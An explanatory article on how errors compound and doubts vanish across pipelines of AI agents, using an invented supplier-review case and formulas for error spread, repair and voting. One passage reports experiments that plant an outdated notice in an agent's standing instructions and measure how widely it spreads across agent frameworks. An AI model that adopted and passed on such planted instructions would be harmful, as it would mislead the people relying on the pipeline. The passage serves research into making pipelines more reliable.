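# How errors compound and doubts disappear as information passes through a pipeline of AI agents

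## Agent pipelines, handoffs and kinds of error

An agent pipeline is a planned sequence of AI programs in which each program works on what earlier ones produced. For example, one program finds documents, another condenses them, another analyses the result, and the last makes a recommendation or takes an action such as placing an order. The last program receives only what the previous one passed on, so a mistake or omission near the start can lead to a confident decision at the end, without the evidence that would have exposed the error.

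### What an agent is

The programs in these pipelines rely on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to text. A model becomes an agent when other software, which engineers call a harness, turns its text into actions such as a database query and returns the results to it as new text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis prepared for the Australian government, defines an LLM-based agent by a repeating loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome. "Planning" here means only that the output would count as planning if a person had written it. The paper also lists ways in which such agents are unreliable. They fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in the wording of their instructions, and frequently misstate their confidence.

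Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the path in code and the model carries out each step. An agent decides its own steps and chooses its own tools. By that standard, many pipelines are workflows, even if some of their steps are agents. Researchers who study pipelines mostly ignore the distinction and call every step an agent, whether it runs in a loop or processes its input once. One agent's step in a pipeline is a *stage*; earlier stages are *upstream* of it and later ones are *downstream*.

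### Why builders split the work

A model works from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount at one time. Whatever an agent reads or tries accumulates there. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes long programming sessions in which every opened file and abandoned idea stays in the window, slowing the responses and raising the cost. A subagent, a separate agent to which the main agent delegates work, can do the bulky reading in its own window and return half a page. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about coding agents, regards this saving of context as the main value of subagents and warns against splitting a task among dozens of specialists.

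Separate agents can also search at the same time. When agents review a proposed change to a program, for instance, one can look for security holes while others check the tests, the style and how well the change fits the rest of the code.

The remaining reason to use several agents is to keep roles apart. An agent with too many tools may pick the wrong one, and instructions for one job may contradict instructions for another. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) gives both as reasons for using subagents, alongside crowded context and parallel work. Separation also lets a builder limit what each agent may do. For example, an agent that reads documents from outside the company doesn't need the power to cancel a contract.

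A drawback of splitting a task among agents with separate context windows is that each knows only what the others tell it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single agent keeps its whole history in view, whereas a group must compress what it knows into messages. In the paper's tests, the effect of splitting ranged from a relative gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%, depending on the task and the layout. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, relayed a similar objection in 2025, that with several agents it is harder to ensure that each has the context it needs.

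Builders disagree about how much to split work among agents, and the advice has shifted as models have improved. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that in several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded specialised instructions when needed had frequently outperformed teams of subagents. Many of those companies had copied their organisation charts, giving each department its own subagent. Some teams are still very large, and a November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Articles* describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. A formal proof is a favourable case because a computer can check each step, and few business decisions can be checked in a comparable way.

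### Chains and orchestrators

The simplest pipeline is a linear chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built one for financial analysis from four copies of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each with different instructions. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer looks for inconsistencies. Each agent after the first receives only its predecessor's text, without the filings, a record of where each number came from, or any indication of how sure the previous agent was. The reviewer can therefore check whether the narrative is internally consistent, but not whether it matches the filings.

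Builders can place a *gate*, an automatic check, between two stages. In one example from Anthropic's guide, a model writes an outline, and the gate checks whether the outline meets certain criteria before the model writes the document.

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called workers or subagents, and combines their results. A chain follows a set order, but an orchestrator can choose the subtasks after seeing the request. This suits work such as programming, where nobody knows in advance how many files will need changes. In a five-stage chain, a fact that the first agent finds must pass through four handoffs to reach the last. With an orchestrator, a worker's finding reaches the orchestrator in one handoff and another worker in two. The orchestrator usually has the original request too, and it can send a worker back for more information.

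The workers then depend on the orchestrator to recognise what is important. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a worker that finds a flaw in a program's login system while another worker is assessing the program's overall design. The flaw matters to the design, but the second worker will learn of it only if the orchestrator sees the connection and passes the finding along. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. Real systems also mix the layouts, so an orchestrator may send one part of a job through a chain and distribute the rest among workers.

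In either layout, each stage passes the next a message called a *handoff*, usually in ordinary prose and sometimes with a file or a table of data. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. Pipelines mostly use the tool-like exchange, but a message can have the expected form and still lack something the next stage needs. One problem for large organisations, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the October advice, is that every change of agent involves a summary that loses something.

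### A supplier review that goes wrong

An invented case shows how such a loss can end in a bad decision. A pump manufacturer buys its metal housings from a firm named Norvale Castings. In October 2026 the purchasing department asks a five-stage pipeline whether to keep the contract, in view of Norvale's latest accounts. Those accounts cover 2025 and show an operating profit of €6.6 million, up from €6.0 million in 2024. The retrieval agent opens the accounts for 2022 instead and sends this to the summarizer:

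> Norvale Castings' annual accounts for the year ended 31 December 2022 show revenue of €48.0 million, operating profit of €4.2 million and bank debt of €9.5 million. The register lists several filings for this company. This one came up first and may not be the most recent.

Every figure is correct for 2022. The year is clearly shown and the agent has flagged its doubt, so a careful reader could correct the mistake in a minute. A later stage may do so, or each one may build on the mistake.

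The summarizer has instructions to give the key figures in a single sentence. It sends the analyst this:

> Norvale Castings has revenue of €48.0 million, an operating profit of €4.2 million and bank debt of €9.5 million.

The summary leaves out both the year and the warning. It would be useful to know what kinds of detail agents tend to omit when they summarize, and whether they are especially likely to omit doubts. Employees also leave doubts out of reports to their superiors, sometimes because they expect their superiors to dislike bad news. It is still unclear whether something similar happens between agents or whether the summarizer just ran out of space.

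The analyst has one more number to work with. Its instructions include the purchasing department's note from the previous review, which recorded the €6.0 million profit for 2024. Taking the undated figure for the current one, it writes:

> Operating profit has fallen by 30% since the last review, from €6.0 million to €4.2 million.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison runs backwards in time, from 2024 to 2022, and a real rise of 10% is reported as a fall of 30%. A checker that sees only the analyst's sentence would probably not notice the error.

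The writer's job is to explain the trend to managers:

> Norvale's profitability is deteriorating. Operating profit has fallen 30% since our last review as higher energy costs reduce its margins, and its supply is now at risk of interruption.

No upstream message mentions energy costs. The writer added them as a cause, one that would fit almost any foundry in almost any bad year. A fluent explanation like this may make the number it explains harder for another model or a person to doubt.

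From this the final agent produces its recommendation:

> End the contract with Norvale Castings and move its orders to another supplier. Confidence: high.

The final agent's advice is reasonable given the information it received, which included no accounts, dates or stated doubts. The retrieval agent chose the wrong filing, and the summarizer removed the details needed to discover this, so anyone investigating the decision afterwards would have to settle which stage caused it. The purchasing manager would have to decide how far to trust a recommendation that looks well supported. The people who built the pipeline would have to decide whether, and at what point, it should have waited for human review.

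### Four kinds of error

The messages about Norvale contain several kinds of fault, and a check that finds one kind may miss another. A *fabricated claim* is a statement with no basis in anything the agent received or looked up, like the writer's remark about energy costs.

An *altered value* is a number, date or name that was right in an agent's source material but is wrong in its message. Singh and Pawar give the example of Boeing's cost of goods sold, what the company spent producing the goods it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the first stage passes on $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the result as well-structured analysis. Singh and Pawar call such errors hallucinations, though other researchers often reserve that word for fabrication. In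 Singh and Pawar's experiments, a program created the errors by changing numbers in the researcher agent's output, so their measurements concern wrong numbers and offer little guidance on missing dates.

An *omission* leaves out information that a later stage needs, as when the summarizer dropped the year. A handoff with an omission is *lossy*. The summarizer could also have dropped the bank debt without affecting the analyst's work, so whether a handoff is lossy depends on what the later stages have to do.

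A *lost qualification* occurs when an agent passes on a claim without the condition or doubt attached to it. The summarizer did this when it passed on the profit figure without the warning that the accounts might be out of date. This is also an omission, but it deserves its own name because it leaves a statement that is more certain than its source.

The retrieval agent's mistake fits none of these descriptions. It picked the wrong document but described it truthfully. Its message became misleading only after the summarizer shortened it, and a check of the retrieval agent's numbers against the filing it opened would have found no errors.

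An error in a message is also different from a failure of the whole task. If the retrieval agent had misreported Norvale's bank debt, the recommendation would have been the same, because no later stage used that number. The final agent can also weigh the facts badly even when every message is accurate. And if Norvale's profit really had collapsed in 2025, the same chain of mistakes would have led, by luck, to defensible advice. Experiments that count wrong statements inside a pipeline therefore measure something different from experiments that count wrong final answers, and a high rate of one kind of error does not establish a high rate of the other.

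Detecting an error does not correct it. Singh and Pawar tested gates in a version of their pipeline that ran on gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model from 2025. The gates compared the numbers in each handoff with reference figures and attached a correction for the next agent when they found a mismatch. In 87 of 266 catches, the wrong value disappeared but the downstream agent failed to carry the correction forward, so the number was missing from the report. A check at the end of the pipeline could not pass on a correction because no agent remained to receive it. In the Norvale case, even if a checker had noticed the missing year, a person or an agent would still have had to return to the register, open the accounts for 2025, and redo the analysis, the explanation and the recommendation to correct the decision.

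## When errors multiply along a pipeline and when they do not

The Norvale pipeline went wrong at its first two stages, and a longer pipeline has more places to go wrong. People often estimate this risk by multiplying the stages' success rates. If each stage is correct 95% of the time, two stages in a row are both correct about 90% of the time, five stages about 77%, and ten stages about 60%. In general, if each of *n* stages is right with probability *p*, the whole pipeline is right with probability *pⁿ*, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. This is the simplest form of *compounding*, the growth of the chance or size of a final error as more stages build on earlier output.

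### What the multiplication assumes

The argument assumes that every stage is equally accurate, that mistakes at different stages are independent, that any mistake ruins the result, and that no later stage repairs one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state nearly the same assumptions before using the formula, and warn that real models violate them. They also solve the formula for the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For an even chance of success, that is 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. So although the formula makes long pipelines look unreliable, it also implies that a small gain in accuracy per stage allows a much longer pipeline.

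The assumption that all stages are equally accurate is the least troublesome, since ten different accuracies can be multiplied as easily as ten equal ones. But the average accuracy can be misleading. Nine stages at 99% and one at 59% have the same average as ten stages at 95%, but all ten are right only 54% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 95% would bring the whole pipeline to 87%, so it matters a lot which stage a builder tries to improve.

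The assumption that stages fail independently is more doubtful. A supplier with complicated accounts, for example, may confuse both the retrieval agent and the analyst. If each of ten stages is 95% accurate, the pipeline could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two stages ever fail on the same task, to 95%, if they all fail on the same tasks. The usual estimate of 60%, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range. Overlapping failures therefore raise the pipeline's overall success rate, but they do harm when one agent is supposed to check another.

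Many mistakes, such as a wrong figure for Norvale's bank debt, also do not affect the final decision. If only half of all mistakes do, ten stages that are each 95% accurate lead to a correct decision about 78% of the time. The share that matters depends on the task. A single wrong move can ruin the solution to a puzzle, but a market report can contain several wrong details and still support the right choice.

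### What correction changes

The assumption that no stage ever repairs a mistake has the largest effect over a long pipeline. Let *e* be the probability that a stage spoils a correct input, and *c* the probability that it repairs a wrong one. If a fraction *x* of a stage's inputs are wrong, the fraction of wrong outputs is

*x*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *x*)*e*

The first term counts wrong inputs that the stage leaves wrong, and the second counts right inputs that it makes wrong. The error rate settles where the stage introduces as many errors as it corrects, so (1 − *x*)*e* = *xc*, which gives *x* = *e*/(*e* + *c*). If a pipeline starts from a correct input, its error rate rises toward this level and after *n* stages equals *e*/(*e* + *c*) multiplied by 1 − (1 − *e* − *c*)ⁿ.

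The following table applies the formula to stages that spoil 5% of their correct inputs.

| Chance that a stage repairs a wrong input | Error after 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 50 stages | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 13% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The top row shows the familiar argument, in which no stage repairs errors and failure eventually becomes certain. If each stage repairs 30% of the wrong inputs it receives, the error rate is about 14% after ten stages and almost the same after fifty. Even if each stage repairs only 10%, the error rate levels off at one in three.

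By the same formula, an extra stage lowers the error rate only if its inputs are wrong more often than *e*/(*e* + *c*). For example, a reviewer might repair 30% of wrong drafts and spoil 5% of right ones. If half the drafts are wrong, it lowers the error rate to 37.5%. If only 5% are wrong, it raises the error rate to about 8%, because it has far more correct drafts to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

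In this model, repair should also make late mistakes more damaging than early ones. If each stage has a 30% chance of repairing a mistake, one made at the first of ten stages has a 4% chance of surviving the other nine, while one made at the last stage can't be repaired. In the Norvale case, an early mistake did more damage because the later stages lacked the information to repair it. An analyst that receives an undated profit figure and has no access to the accounts can't restore the year.

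The formula's main weakness is that it treats the repair rate *c* as a fixed property of a stage, when it depends on the kind of error and on what other information the stage has. An analyst might catch nearly every impossible date but almost no wrong profit figures that look plausible. Singh and Pawar's reviewer, which never saw the filings, must have had a repair rate close to zero for wrong but consistent figures. The table can help a builder think about a pipeline, but they would have to measure *e* and *c* for each stage and each kind of error before using it as a forecast.

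### What happens when several agents share a task

Kim and colleagues measured whole systems rather than single stages. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models (including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with six sets of test tasks and five architectures. One architecture was a single agent. In the "independent" architecture, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralized" one, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In the "decentralized" one, the agents debated as equals. The "hybrid" one had an orchestrator and some direct communication between workers. None of the five is a chain of specialised stages like the Norvale pipeline, so the results apply mainly to systems with orchestrators.

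The largest gain, the 80.8% mentioned earlier, came on questions for a financial analyst, where an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Such questions are easy to divide, since one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The largest loss, 70.0%, came when independent agents did planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. They succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for agents with an orchestrator and 56.8% for a single agent.

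That loss could also have causes other than handoff errors. In one planning task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary. Kim and colleagues gave all architectures the same total budget of text, so every message between agents left less text for working on the problem. A team with a larger budget might have lost less. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using several agents was close to zero, a relative change of −0.3%.

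### The "17.2 times" figure

Kim and colleagues also write that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. They define the 17.2 figure as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that a team of independent agents gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent. The figure is a "trace-level" estimate, derived from the logs of what the agents wrote during a run.

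For wrong final results, the paper defines a separate ratio, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios calculated from its average success rates are slightly lower. The single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and the independent agents on 37.0%, so their error rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The other three architectures have ratios between 0.98 and 1.03, so they failed about as often as the single agent.

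A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible here. An error rate can't exceed 1, so with a single-agent error rate of 0.534, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.534, or 1.87. A 17-fold increase would be possible only if the single agent failed on less than 6% of tasks. The maximum differs between sets of tasks. On the Minecraft tasks it was 2.31, and the independent agents' ratio reached 1.92.

Agents in the independent architecture never read one another's work, so one agent's mistake cannot pass to the next. The trace-level factor did not predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of each system (*p* = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate did (*p* = 0.022): a high factor was associated with worse results on tasks that one agent already did well. But this result was not significant after they corrected for testing many effects at once. The factor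 also has only one value per architecture, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other differences between the architectures.

The study offers better evidence that checking removes some errors. In the three architectures where agents or an orchestrator examined the others' work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. With an orchestrator, failures to use earlier information also fell to 8.3%, from a baseline of 15.8–25.2%. The hybrid architecture did worse than the baseline on accumulated numerical errors, at 26.4% against 20.9–24.1%. Yet the orchestrated teams completed almost the same share of tasks as the single agent, 46.3% against 46.6%.

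Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This resembles the reviewer that spoils good drafts, although they attribute it to coordination overhead. They call it their most robust finding, but it rests on a statistical interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents, which loses significance when they allow for having only six sets of tasks (*p* = 0.105). The 45% threshold still matched the results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in programming and command-line work, so it seems a reasonable rule of thumb for deciding what to test.

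### How one claim spreads through a network

The error rates so far are for a pipeline whose state is either right or wrong. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a single false claim from agent to agent, using mathematics close to that used for epidemics. An agent has "adopted" the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability *β*, the transmission rate. It drops the claim with probability *δ*, the recovery rate, through self-correction, outside checks or not mentioning it again.

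If *sᵢ* is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim, its value in the next round is

(1 − *δ*)*sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*)[1 − ∏(1 − *βsⱼ*)]

where the product runs over the agents *j* whose messages *i* reads. The first part is the chance that the agent had the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the claim and that at least one of its sources passed it on. An agent with three misled sources is therefore more likely to adopt the claim than an agent with one.

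The equation represents the network as a table *A* that records which agents read which others. While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads faster than it dies out if *βρ*(*A*) is greater than *δ*. The spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), describes how quickly the number of routes through the network grows with each further message. It is 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 0 for a one-way chain, because every route stops at the last agent.

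Xie and colleagues fitted the two rates to experiments with five agents over five rounds, repeated 20 times for each layout.

| Layout | *ρ*(*A*) | Transmission *β* | Recovery *δ* | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| All read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In the chain, the claim reached 92% of the agents even though it should have faded by the amplification test, since the chain's *βρ*(*A*) is zero and therefore below its recovery rate. The test applies to claims that grow by circulating, but a claim can do its damage in a chain by passing each agent once. With a transmission rate of 0.92, it has a 72% chance of getting through four handoffs at the first attempt, and later rounds give it more chances. For a one-way pipeline, the useful quantity is therefore *β* itself,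 which corresponds to 1 − *c* in the earlier formula. The test becomes relevant when a pipeline contains a loop, for example when a reviewer returns drafts to the writer and the two can repeat each other's mistakes.

The fitted values also give little information about how often agents correct real errors. In these runs the "claim" was a random codeword with no connection to any task, and the experimenters counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact codeword. The codeword wasn't false, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and a recovery rate near zero was to be expected. The close fit is also weak support, because the procedure adjusted two rates to match only four points on an averaged curve. Xie and colleagues describe the amplification test as a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

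A second experiment used a more realistic mistake, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, placed in the first agent's standing instructions. It covered six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of them every agent adopted the notice, and in the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, 89.2% did, even though several of these systems included a reviewer. In systems with a hub, the notice spread much further from the hub than from a single worker. In one built with LangGraph, it reached all the agents when given to the hub but only 9.7% when given to a worker. With CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

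An orchestrator can thus stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but it can also spread its own. The percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary errors, because an agent has good reason to follow its standing instructions. It has less reason to rely on a doubtful sentence in a handoff, which another document in a working pipeline may contradict.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

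All these models assume that a stage's accuracy stays the same during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple task that required no planning and no knowledge beyond a list they supplied. The list contained common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the language model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

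Most of the models, which came from the 2025 Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. The first turn is easier than the others because it adds a number to zero, but accuracy also kept falling over later turns.

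To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the growing length of the text caused part of the drop. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and the more they inserted, the further it fell. They call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Larger models were better at handling long text but no better at handling a record full of errors. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, showed the effect.

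Self-conditioning requires an earlier mistake in view, so it can't explain why runs stop being flawless. But a run that has gone wrong once tends to go wrong again, which makes recovery less likely than a formula with constant rates would suggest. The effect may extend beyond arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked similar. They caution that it is hard to tell which steps in such runs are correct.

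Two remedies worked. When Qwen3 models had "thinking" switched on, so that they wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Gemma 3 12B continued correctly for longer when it was shown only its most recent turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checking filled the context window and introduced new mistakes.

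The second remedy resembles a pipeline in which each stage starts with a fresh context window. Not seeing the previous agent's failed attempts may protect a new stage, but the stage still receives that agent's result, including any error in it. Trimming the record worked in this task only because the latest total contained everything the next turn needed.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest counterexample to the multiplication argument is a pipeline that completed more than a million stages without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models became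 unreliable beyond five or six disks, which take at least 31 and 63 moves respectively.

The system gave each move to a separate agent running on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It then passed its own move and the resulting position to the next agent. At an error rate of one in a thousand, typical for short answers in this experiment, a plain chain of this length would almost certainly fail.

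Voting made the difference. For each move the system asked for several answers and continued until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

This probability rises quickly with *k*. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a required lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

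Voting lowers *e* in the earlier formula by removing mistakes before the handoff, so a later stage doesn't have to notice them. For the ten stages that are each right 95% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would cut the final error rate from 40% to about 0.15% and take an average of 3.3 attempts per stage. The tiny steps are essential because if one agent made many moves before each vote, two attempts would have to agree on every move to count as the same answer, and the number of attempts needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves.

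The calculation holds only if separate attempts go wrong in different places. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never made a mistake on the same move. In the full task, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced these shared mistakes by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which often came from confused reasoning. If a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a theoretical work that compares agent systems with gene networks, likewise lists correlated errors among the limits on what a second, supposedly independent approval can achieve.

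Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma 3 12B on the running-total task, where it brought only a marginal improvement. One difference is that their model was given its whole record at every vote, while each agent in the Hanoi system received only the current position. Attempts that start from the same misleading record may well share its mistakes, though neither team tested this explanation.

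The Hanoi task is also unusually well suited to the method because the researchers supplied the strategy, each step had a single correct answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a given plan from insight, such as working out the plan, and leave insight mostly to future work. They also consider it an open question which important problems can be divided into such small steps.

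Parts of a business pipeline do have this form. Several agents could each copy the operating profit from Norvale's accounts, and a vote would remove most copying errors. A vote on the summary would be less useful, because voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and other copies of the summarizer, with the same one-sentence limit, might well leave out the year too.

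## What is lost when one agent summarizes for the next

Every figure in the Norvale summary matched the source accounts. Even if the summarizer had used the safer wording "Norvale's accounts for a recent year show an operating profit of €4.2 million", the analyst couldn't have worked out which year that was. A summary can therefore be entirely true and still omit information the next agent needs to reach the right answer, and a check that looks only for false statements will miss the omission.

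### A limit on what later stages can recover

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, limits how far later work can make up for such a loss. Its measure of what one thing reveals about another is mutual information. *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, usually in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose three things form a chain, *X* → *Y* → *Z*, in which *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. The *data-processing inequality* then states that

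*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

In words, nothing that anyone makes from *Y* alone can carry more information about *X* than *Y* does.

In the Norvale case, let *X* be the year of the accounts that the retrieval agent opened, *Y* the agent's message, and *Z* the summary. If the years 2022 to 2025 were equally likely beforehand, *Y* provides two bits of information about *X*, enough to identify one year out of four. If the profit figures give no clue to the year, *Z* provides none. An analyst that reads only *Z* will guess the year correctly one time in four, however capable the model is.

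The limit applies only when the later stage has no source for the facts besides the summary. A model may remember something relevant from its training, or have another document to compare with the summary. If the Norvale analyst's note from the previous review had listed the profit for 2022 as well as 2024, the analyst could have recognised the €4.2 million.

*Re-grounding* means deliberately showing a later stage the original problem or source again, beside the previous stage's message. The stage then has both *Y* and *Z*. Because the summarizer made *Z* from *Y*, the two together carry exactly as much information about *X* as *Y* alone. Re-grounding can therefore restore what a summary dropped, but not add what the source never contained. Seeing the retrieval agent's message would have given the Norvale analyst the year and the warning, but not the figures for 2025.

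*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the inequality to argue that one agent with the full context should do at least as well as a group that exchanges messages. An agent with the full context could write the same message for itself and use the same rule to answer from it, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than that of an agent that sees only the message.

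Real models don't reach that lowest rate. The inequality accounts for the amount of information in a text but not for how hard it is to use. A model may overlook the one relevant sentence in a long document, so a summary that isolates that sentence can lead to better answers even though it contains less information. Tran and Kiela allow for this by supposing that the single agent works from a degraded version of its context. The inequality then doesn't determine which design is better, because the messages come from the full context and may preserve something that the degraded version lacks. *PACE* (2026) notes that the argument also requires both designs to have the same reasoning budget, and that several agents can avoid the limit when a task needs separate contexts or outside tools running in parallel.

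Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several facts in succession. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team equal budgets of reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a chain of workers averaged 36.4% correct, against 29.0% for the single agent. With 500 tokens, the single agent led by 39.0% to 37.6%. That lead is small, so the main finding is that dividing up the reasoning brought no gain on questions like these.

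### How much accuracy a handoff can cost

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *The Decomposition Tax* by running the same pipelines with and without re-grounding. They used 21 open-weight models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. They gave each version of a pipeline 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a set of school-level word problems with awkward numbers, or MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

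The main pipeline had four stages. The first listed the problem's quantities and the question, a later one set up the arithmetic, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the re-grounded version, it also received the original problem, placed above that output. Both versions used the same model, instructions and maximum length for each answer. Bu and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax.

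The largest difference came from Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the re-grounded one. Unlike Singh and Pawar's runs, these had no planted errors, so the 40.5-point loss came from handoffs that worked as designed. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline at the standard length limit, 17 showed a statistically clear loss on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

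Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, which might by itself improve accuracy. To test this, the researchers gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard. They replaced the words of the problem with underscores, leaving at most one real word but keeping the layout. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, but accuracy was half a point to one point lower than in the strict version.

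Bu and colleagues had predicted that copying half of the problem's words would recover at least 30% of the loss, but it recovered almost nothing. Copying three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. This may be because a mathematical problem with one condition missing is often as unsolvable as one with several missing. If so, the share of a document that a summary keeps is a poor measure of how useful the summary is.

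The researchers did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where Gemma's largest loss occurred. They also did not let the strict version use the extra tokens for a second attempt or longer reasoning, which would be the fairest test of whether re-grounding is the best use of those tokens.

### What the message keeps and how it is written

Some of the instructions produced *condensing* handoffs, which kept only the numerical quantities and the question. Others produced *preserving* handoffs, which also kept the relationships between the quantities. For a problem in which one tank holds 40 litres more than another and the two together hold 340 litres, a condensing handoff might list 40 litres, 340 litres and the question of how much the larger tank holds. Each item is correct, but the list doesn't show the next stage whether 40 litres is the difference between the tanks, the size of one of them, or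 the amount of water already inside.

Pipelines with condensing handoffs lost 15.2 points on average, while those with preserving handoffs lost 3.9. The condensing pipelines also used lists while the preserving ones used prose, so Bu and colleagues varied condensation and format separately in a three-stage pipeline. The table shows how much accuracy Gemma 3 12B lost on MATH-500 without re-grounding.

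| What the handoff keeps | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

Asking the stage that wrote the list to include "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0, but Gemma is an extreme case. The same request reduced the loss on all nine models tested on MATH-500, by an average of 6.3 points, and on three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Writing prose reduced the loss across the nine models by an average of 5.2 points.

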